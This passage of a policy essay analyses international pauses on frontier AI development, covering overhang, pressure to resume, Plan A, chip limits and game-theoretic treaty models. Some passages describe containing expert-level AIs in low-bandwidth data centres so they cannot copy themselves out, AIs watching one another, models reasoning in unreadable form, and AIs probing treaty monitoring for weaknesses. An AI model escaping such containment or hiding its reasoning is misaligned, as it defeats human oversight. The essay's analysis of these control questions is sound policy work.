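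Barnett thought an indefinite pause was dangerous and would probably do more harm than good. He also doubted that separate states could sustain one, because more people would be able to afford to train dangerous systems as chips and algorithms improved. The price of computing has historically halved every two to three years, so even a ban that made chips eleven times more expensive might delay this by only about a decade. To sustain the pause for longer, governments might need worldwide surveillance. Bostrom describes a similar outcome, in which the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control them. In that case, the pause could fail even if governments sincerely refused to resume development.

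### Which response is more likely

A growing jump could be a reason to restart now or to keep waiting, depending on a government's plans and its time left in office. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restarting today carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that each year the overhang added two percentage points while safety research removed one. Restarting after four years would then carry a 14 percent risk. A government that was certain to restart eventually should do it now. A government willing to accept a permanent ban could avoid the risk by never restarting. A government with four years left in office could avoid the 10 percent risk during its own term by waiting, but would leave its successor a worse decision.

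If safety research removed three percentage points of risk a year instead, the risk would fall to 6 percent after four years, and even a government certain to restart would have a reason to wait. Barnett's prediction is most worrying when the overhang grows faster than safety improves, because each delay then makes the next decision harder.

Bostrom suggests that governments might postpone a launch anyway because an immediate cost feels much larger than the same cost later, just as someone who has decided to swim may still balk at getting into cold water. They could then set a new launch date each time the old one arrived. Even consistent decision-makers could keep postponing if the people in charge are always too young and healthy to feel much hurry, since each new group can have good reasons to wait a few more decades.

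A rival could make waiting riskier than restarting. Suppose officials thought there was a 5 percent chance each year of a secret breakout, and that a breakout would carry a 60 percent risk of catastrophe, Carlsmith's figure for a rival that builds superintelligence first. Four years of waiting would then carry a risk of about 11 percent, slightly more than restarting today. Even a government that wanted to leave the decision to its successor would have a reason to restart. This comparison understates the risk of restarting, because it ignores the race that would probably follow. Bostrom also thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, which worries him more if one dominant country or an international body with wide discretion controls the timing.

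The outcome would therefore depend a lot on who can end the pause and what they fear most:

| | Pressure to resume wins if | Refusal to resume wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each rival can restart on its own | One international body must approve |
| If nobody acts | The pause expires | The ban stays |
| Monitoring | Officials doubt that it would catch a breakout in time | Officials trust it |
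| Main fear | A rival's lead | The jump after a restart |
| Test for restarting | Developers can pass it | Developers must prove something nobody can prove |
| Existing AI | Brings disappointing benefits | Brings large benefits |

Some of these conditions could favor resuming while others favor continuing the pause. Officials might trust the inspectors but fear a rival's lead because the cap had let the rival catch up. They might then extend the pause in public while preparing to leave it, as the Soviet government did in the summer of 1961.

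Bostrom's comparison of three kinds of pause fits the first row of the table. A leading company can use some of its lead to work on safety, but the pause ends when a competitor catches up, and leads last only a few months. Anthropic's six-week delay was a small pause of this kind. A government moratorium can last longer, and it is more likely to become permanent if a popular movement against AI brings it about than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A strictly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development couldn't continue anywhere. Better enforcement would therefore reduce the pressure to resume but make the pause more likely to become permanent.

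In a pause between the United States and China, pressure to resume seems a greater danger than refusal to resume in the first few years. Either government could restart without the other's permission, and inspectors would still be learning their work. Even some strong supporters of a pause accept rivalry as grounds for ending one. Lifland, replying to Amodei for the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing. That condition is narrower than Johnson's, but a government under pressure could easily announce that the talks had failed.

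Barnett's prediction becomes more plausible if a pause lasts through that period. By then, people might have come to trust the monitoring somewhat, the jump would be larger, and many officials would have spent their careers enforcing the ban.

### Other ways a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 dangers of a pause or a campaign to get one, and some besides permanent bans and overhang would also affect how a pause ended. A pause that came too early could convince people that it had been pointless and make them less willing to pause when it mattered. A pause could also cause a recession, after which people might see the world as a fight over limited resources, and that would make it harder to renew a treaty with a rival. It would also leave people facing the dangers of existing AI for longer without the help of stronger systems, and a cyberattack during that time could become an argument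 for ending the pause.

An exemption for national security could be especially damaging. Bostrom expects it to move AI work from civilian companies to the military, where the work would be less open, focus more on destructive uses and perhaps include less competent safety work. The exemption would also give a rival good reason to believe the pause wasn't real. Voters might think AI development had stopped while defence officials on both sides knew it was continuing.

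Enforcement creates other dangers. Badly written rules could burden useful products without reducing the serious risks. Governments could build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause, and use it in ways that push society toward totalitarianism. Officials who ran such a system would have a reason to continue the pause whether or not it still made anyone safer.

Bostrom doesn't give probabilities for these dangers, so the length of his list is little evidence of whether a pause would do more harm than good. He worried that calls for a pause would lead AI companies to close ranks and play down the risks, but in September 2026 the heads of several leading companies warned about the risks themselves. He also worried that such calls would draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition. Johnson's reply fits that fear, though Bessent was already talking about China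 in June.

The danger of pausing too early has probably shrunk since 2023. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense then because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He calls the current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong.

### What a pause gains if progress catches up

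Supporters of pausing reply that a delay can be useful even if developers later recover all the lost progress. The post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that a pause buys time whenever dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. This can be put in numbers. Let N be the years until dangerous AI would arrive without a pause. If a pause lasts T years and developers then recover a share c of the missed progress at once, dangerous AI arrives after

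T + max(0, N − c × T) years

For a five-year cap on training, the delay compared with no pause is:

| Arrival without a pause | A fifth recovered (c = 0.2) | Three quarters recovered (c = 0.75) | Everything recovered (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| 4 years | 4 years | 1.25 years | 1 year |
| 10 years | 4 years | 1.25 years | None |

People who expect dangerous AI within two years therefore have good reason to want a five-year pause, however large the overhang. For people who expect it in ten years, the value of the same pause depends almost entirely on how quickly developers catch up. If catching up takes time, the delays are longer than these.

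Critics of pausing can accept the table and still object that some years of research are more useful than others. Without a pause, researchers would work with a series of gradually stronger models. After a pause, they might go from today's models to dangerous ones in a single jump and miss the stage at which they would have learned most. According to the post, this objection holds only if the overhang runs out very fast. If the dangerous stage of ordinary development would last about two years, researchers would lose much only if developers got through the accumulated progress within months, which the author doubts they could do.

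One commenter thought this too optimistic, and expected about 90 percent of the problem to remain if a pause stopped only the largest training runs. Another worried that the cap might push researchers towards new designs that were harder to oversee than today's language models. But the cap might also lead them to build better tools around existing models, which the second commenter considered the best chance of keeping AI under control.

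How much delay is enough depends on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years. If Lifland is right, the 1.25 years in the middle column would help but fall far short, and a government that lifted the pause because it had gained a year would be resuming too soon.

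## When urgency leads to preparation

How much safety work people do during a pause depends partly on how long they expect it to last. If they expect it to be permanent, they have no reason to prepare for its end. Fear that the pause will collapse gives officials a reason to fund safety work, as long as they expect researchers to have time to finish it.

A rough calculation shows how strong this reason is. Suppose a pause has the same chance of collapsing every year, and a safety project is useful only if researchers finish it before the collapse. The table gives the chance that researchers finish the project and the pause then collapses within 20 years of its start, making the work necessary.

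| Yearly chance of collapse | Two-year project | Five-year project | Ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 13% | 9% |
| 10% | 69% | 47% | 23% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |

People have little reason to start any of these projects during a very stable pause. When the yearly chance of collapse rises from 1 to 10 percent, all three become more valuable. At 30 percent, the two-year project is about 18 times as likely to pay off as the ten-year one, and at 50 percent even the two-year project looks doubtful. Fear of a collapse therefore favours preparation in general up to a point, and only quick work beyond it.

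Officials may not do what the calculation shows they would have reason to do. American officials also had reason to prepare for a Soviet breakout in missile defence, but they cut the budget for most of a decade.

### Approving one stage at a time

Carlsmith expects a halt lasting decades to be very hard to sustain. Many groups could develop AI unsafely, a new government might pull out of the treaty, and states can't easily check that their rivals have stopped working on algorithms. But a large coalition that controlled chips could probably hold for a few years. Carlsmith thinks those years would be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first.

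Carlsmith would use a pause mainly for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Researchers would work with real AI systems and have AI do much of the research, since human specialists are few and slow. A treaty would therefore have to leave researchers enough chips and sufficiently capable models.

Carlsmith also argues for picturing a pause as restraint that continues at every new level of capability, rather than as one long break before the old race resumes. A responsible scaling policy works similarly, committing an AI company to stronger safeguards before it builds stronger systems. To take the next step, a developer would submit a safety case, a written argument that the step is safe, and an outside evaluator would approve or reject it. The standard could change with circumstances, so evaluators might accept weaker evidence if an unapproved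 project elsewhere were catching up, which would make waiting more dangerous.

Some supporters of a pause want evidence close to formal proof. Carlsmith thinks this could be a mistake, because waiting is also dangerous. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. On those figures, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Researchers could probably keep achieving that for years, though maybe not for decades.

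Staged approval gives developers a reason to prepare even if nobody is frightened, an advantage Carlsmith doesn't stress. An AI company that knew which tests it had to pass could work towards them, as aircraft companies did with quiet supersonic flight, whether or not any rival was close behind.

The method suits a single country better than two rivals, because each rival would expect an international evaluator to leak its secrets to the other. The two countries could avoid this by sharing everything, but the leader would then lose its advantage in algorithms. Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted evaluation as a possible solution but leaves open whether it would work.

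### Pausing in order to negotiate

Under Lifland's proposal, the United States would stop first and negotiate afterwards, so the pause would begin before the plan for using it was settled. Stopping early is partly meant to show China that the United States is serious. The talks would aim for either Plan A or what the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, a much longer global halt. If the talks failed, the United States would resume slowly while trying to slow China down by other means.

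In Plan A, as described in *A short summary of AI 2040*, countries declare their computing infrastructure, the whole world stops training new models, and a long negotiation follows. Training then resumes under the new rules. The most urgent preparation in this version is the treaty.

There might not be much time to write an agreement. Aaron Scher and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Gan uses 12 months for a similar situation. The nuclear talks that opened in October 1958 took almost five years to produce even a partial test ban. A government that had drafted its terms and tested its monitoring equipment before the pause would have a much better chance of reaching an agreement in time.

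In Plan A, the agreement's likely collapse also serves as a deadline. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says the work should be done within a decade or two, partly because arms control agreements break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, by Alexander's count. A secret project using chips that inspectors had missed might also succeed after somewhat more than a decade. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would gradually let people train dangerous systems on ordinary university hardware.

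A deadline of this length corresponds roughly to a yearly collapse risk of 5 to 10 percent in the table above. Fear of collapse is most useful at about that level of risk, and the deadline still leaves time for projects that take several years.

### How joint safety research could prolong a pause

Safety research might also make the pause last longer. In Gan's model, growing compute makes cheating quicker and monitoring more expensive, until the agreement in the main example fails at month 18.9. *Agreements Have a Clock* then adds a treaty term requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader for as long as both comply. Inspectors verify this research along with the pause. Without the term, the follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate.

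The calculation starts from a simulated 36-month pause. Matching the leader's safety research cuts the global risk of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, which is a 32 percent reduction before rounding. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk that the game assigns to joint restraint, and gets 6.8 percent. Each country values survival with a half share of control at 3, and pausing costs it 0.2, so joint restraint becomes worth

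(1 − 0.068) × 3 − 0.2 ≈ 2.6

instead of 2.5. Breaking out unanswered is still worth 3.2, and a race is still worth 1.0.

This small gain helps in two ways. Cheating becomes less tempting because a country that cheats now gives up something better. Temptation, calculated as the logarithm of 2.2 divided by the advantage of restraint over a race, falls from 0.383 to about 0.32. Both countries will also pay for more monitoring because the agreement is worth more to them. The shortest response window the agreement can tolerate is the temptation divided by the most monitoring they will pay for.

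| | Original agreement | With matched safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe if both comply | 10% | 6.8% |
| Value of joint restraint | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Temptation to break out | 0.383 | about 0.32 |
| Most monitoring the countries will pay for | 0.056 | about 0.059 |
| Shortest workable response window | 6.89 months | 5.44 months |
| Last month the agreement can hold | 18.9 | 25.5 |

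The follower's catch-up time shrinks exactly as before, but it now reaches the critical length more than six months later. Each further percentage-point reduction in the risk adds about two months, and at a risk of 5 percent the agreement would last until month 29.2. Checking the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still gains time if that cost rises by less than 27 percent.

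So preparation can prolong the pause that makes it possible. But this result depends on the game's assumption that safety research makes only joint restraint safer, while the risks of a breakout and a race stay at 20 and 40 percent. That assumption seems too convenient, because a country that left the agreement would stop doing the matched research but its scientists would keep what they had learned.

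Suppose the 32 percent cut also applied to the risks from breakouts and races. Gan doesn't calculate this case, but the same formulas make a breakout worth 3.52 and a race 1.38. The shortest workable response window rises to about 12.6 months, but the follower needs only 12 months to catch up at the start, so the agreement could never begin. This happens because countries have less reason to avoid a safer race. The benefit of matched research disappears once a little over a quarter of the risk reduction carries over to breakouts and races.

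Very high risks are an exception. When risks are that high, safety research makes the threat to restart believable, as it did in the version of the game that used the scenario's own risks.

The kind of preparation can therefore affect whether a pause lasts. Joint inspection teams and emergency hotlines are of very little use to a country that breaks the treaty and resumes alone, but a better alignment technique could help that country as much as any other. Spending a treaty's first years on shared institutions would do more to keep it in force than spending them on alignment research, though the research would be more useful to whoever eventually resumed.

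### The rules of four designs

Depending on what it stops, a pause needs more or less preparation and leaves more or less time for it. The simplest design caps only training, which lets both the overhang and the reasons for suspicion grow.

Plan A has many more rules. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. The two governments would then find the existing chips and move nearly all of them to data centres that both could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten. Preparing the necessary monitoring technology would take a year or two.

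Companies would keep training and selling AI in the audited data centres, but they would have to publish their algorithms and stay under a capability ceiling that both countries raised at the same rate. The ceiling would stop rising in the mid-2030s, and development would restart in 2040.

Preparation is the main purpose of those last years. Huge numbers of expert-level AIs would work on alignment inside data centres with too little bandwidth for the AIs to copy themselves out quickly. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to humans. The plan assumes that these AIs are weak enough to contain and capable enough to be useful, but not that they are trustworthy. Kokotajlo is not confident about any of this. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and reports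 Kokotajlo's estimate that even if it does, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would begin a pause much earlier and keep it in place much longer. Besides limiting training runs, it would require any collection of more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. It would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

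The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending it: a field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years, wide agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project that the whole world can monitor. Leaders might also want answers to unemployment and concentrated power before resuming. Scher and colleagues write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

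Few new algorithms would accumulate under this agreement, but chips still could, because factories could keep making them for monitored sites. The stock of chips is already large. At the efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could carry out the largest permitted training run in under half an hour. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could quickly break out of the agreement with the chips it already had. If states dismantled the chips and factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people could no longer use much of existing AI.

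#### Limiting chips instead

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that Plan A would build up a dangerous amount of computing power. By Davidson's reading of the scenario, total compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. On that estimate, the explosion would be 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040, when a process that would have taken a year in 2030 could take less than a day.

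Unused algorithms would also accumulate, because Plan A makes research public but forbids using techniques that look too dangerous. A country that broke the deal could then adopt all of them almost at once.

Plan A relies on a threat to prevent this. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in a place such as Mongolia, where China could destroy them if it caught the Americans cheating, and China would put its own within American reach. Davidson doubts that either would carry out the threat. A government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own in return. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which could be most of the physical economy. Fear of retaliation, which in a nuclear standoff discourages the attack that everyone wants to prevent, would here discourage the attack that is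 supposed to punish cheating.

Davidson would begin by banning new AI chips and chip factories, while letting AI improve slowly through software. Chip production would halt, but training and research would continue slowly. Much less overhang would build up, and progress would be easier to slow or stop. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement, who had worked on the scenario for months, also favours heavy limits on the supply of compute, and guesses that in many cases these limits alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

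The main drawback is that software progress is probably less safe. With plenty of chips, developers can run large models that write out their reasoning in words people can read. Smaller, more efficient models might reason in strings of numbers that nobody can follow. Software ideas also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but thinks governments should start with chip limits because they could relax them later, while factories and data centres would be much harder to get rid of once built.

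### What each design does to urgency

| Design | What accumulates | Main reason for suspicion | What keeps the matter urgent | Preparation it makes easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training alone | Chips and algorithms | Secret training in existing data centres | A growing jump and a shrinking response window | Research on frozen models, with plenty of chips |
| Plan A | Chips and forbidden algorithms | Hidden chips, or tampering with the audits | The 2040 restart and fear of an early collapse | Alignment research done by expert-level AI |
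| Limits on chip supply | Little, if developers use new software as it arrives | Leaked algorithms on hidden chips | New models, arriving slowly | Research on gradually stronger systems |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Chips, if people keep buying them | Secret research | Very little once the rules are routine | Slow research and new institutions |

A design that removes the overhang makes resumption safer, because developers would have less to release at once, but it also removes one possible reason for officials to stay interested. At the other extreme, the cap on training alone would give officials plenty of reasons to prepare, because it would make ending the pause more dangerous every year.

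Leaving an overhang in place just to frighten officials would be perverse. Governments can instead keep work going with fixed review dates, permanent budgets, and approval tests that developers want to pass, none of which makes a restart more dangerous. The agencies that Peters and Hogwood counted outlived the alarm that created them, and the heads of the American weapons laboratories still report every year on a test halt that most people have forgotten. A neglected programme can at least recover its funding, as missile defence did, but an overhang is hard to undo.

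The choice is less clear for very pessimistic people. Davidson concedes that if an ordinary intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. In that case, the extra chips might give safety researchers their only real chance. But if compute shortages would otherwise have prevented an explosion, accumulating chips could create the danger that the pause was meant to avoid. The risk also depends on more than speed, since several years of good alignment research could make even a fast explosion safer than a slow one that began today.

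Plan A's pause would last five years, but in Gan's model even matched safety research extends the agreement only to month 25.5. Gan assumes that compute quadruples every year, however, while under Plan A it would grow only about 1.3 to 2 times a year from 2034. The response window would then shrink roughly two to six times more slowly, so an end at month 18.9 could move to anywhere from about month 38 to month 113, a range that includes Plan A's 60 months. But Plan A would also bring China close to the United States in chips and give it the same algorithms, and Gan finds that near-equal rivals have the least time to respond.

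### Research without stronger models

Safety research might slow down if scientists had no new models to study. Amodei thinks they could still learn a great deal from existing ones, but nobody knows for how many years. Plan A avoids the problem by stopping late, when AI is already as capable as the best human experts. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anybody trains a dangerous system, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

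They also doubt that AI can do the necessary research. Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, stronger ones might be too dangerous to build, and people would find it hard to tell whether any of them were really helping. Carlsmith is more hopeful and thinks it would be a mistake to abandon this work in favour of a ban.

If alignment research did stall, people could use the time in other ways, but most are slow. Some supporters of a long halt want to raise human intelligence first, so that more capable people can solve the problem. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade. Copying a human brain into a computer might produce faster researchers, but one estimate Carlsmith cites is that fewer than 500 people work directly on that. Anyone who thought the pause had a 30 percent chance of collapsing each year would have little reason to start either kind of project.

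Safety research done by AI requires chips, and the more chips a treaty allows for it, the larger the hardware overhang becomes. Tight limits on chip supply would reduce the danger of a treaty collapse, but also the amount of safety research.

### Quick and visible work

Officials who expect a pause to collapse have good reason to prefer quick projects. They may also prefer them for a bad reason: ministers can announce them, and it is easy to tell a parliament how many data centres were inspected or how much was spent on safety. Scher and colleagues want a record of success lasting years before anyone resumes development, and a crash programme can't provide that.

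Matched safety research could suffer from this too. Inspectors can check how many chips a country gives to safety work more easily than whether it has learned anything. A country that wanted to save its best researchers for something else could meet its obligation with long, useless computations.

Even if governments sincerely tried to speed up safety research, they might gain less than they hoped. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to it, so quadrupling that share would make learning only 1.5 times as fast. These assumptions are not based on measurements, but they would probably seem plausible to anyone who has tried to speed up research by adding money.

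Slow work can still be useful after a pause collapses. Project Vela's satellites flew two years after the 1958 halt in nuclear testing had ended, but by then a new treaty banned nuclear tests in space, and the satellites were needed to detect violations. The table at the start of this section leaves out the value of such work. Governments have more reason to fund verification research that takes five or ten years if they expect a failed pause to be followed by another attempt.

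### The same laboratories and skills

The people who understand frontier models best can make them safer or more capable, using the same chips and often the same methods for both. Keeping them at work on safety during a pause would therefore also keep them ready to resume capabilities work. Similarly, stockpile stewardship at American nuclear laboratories replaced nuclear tests after 1992 but also preserved the ability to design new warheads.

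Automated AI researchers would make the problem worse. Davidson worries that a country planning to cheat could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse to do this, but admits that people who want to strengthen the monitoring also have to study its weaknesses. Enhancing human intelligence could have drawbacks too. In a reply to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's writers points out that people with enhanced intelligence might race to superintelligence faster.

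A rival therefore can't tell much from a country's preparations. More safety researchers, better tests and larger stocks of chips could mean that it wants to resume carefully in ten years or suddenly next month. Countries could reduce the uncertainty by doing the work in declared laboratories, with foreign inspectors present and dates for each new stage set long in advance. The inspectors would then at least see when a country was getting ready to leave the pause. American officials did not see such preparations in the summer of 1961, before the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. But what the inspectors saw might persuade their own governments to get ready too.
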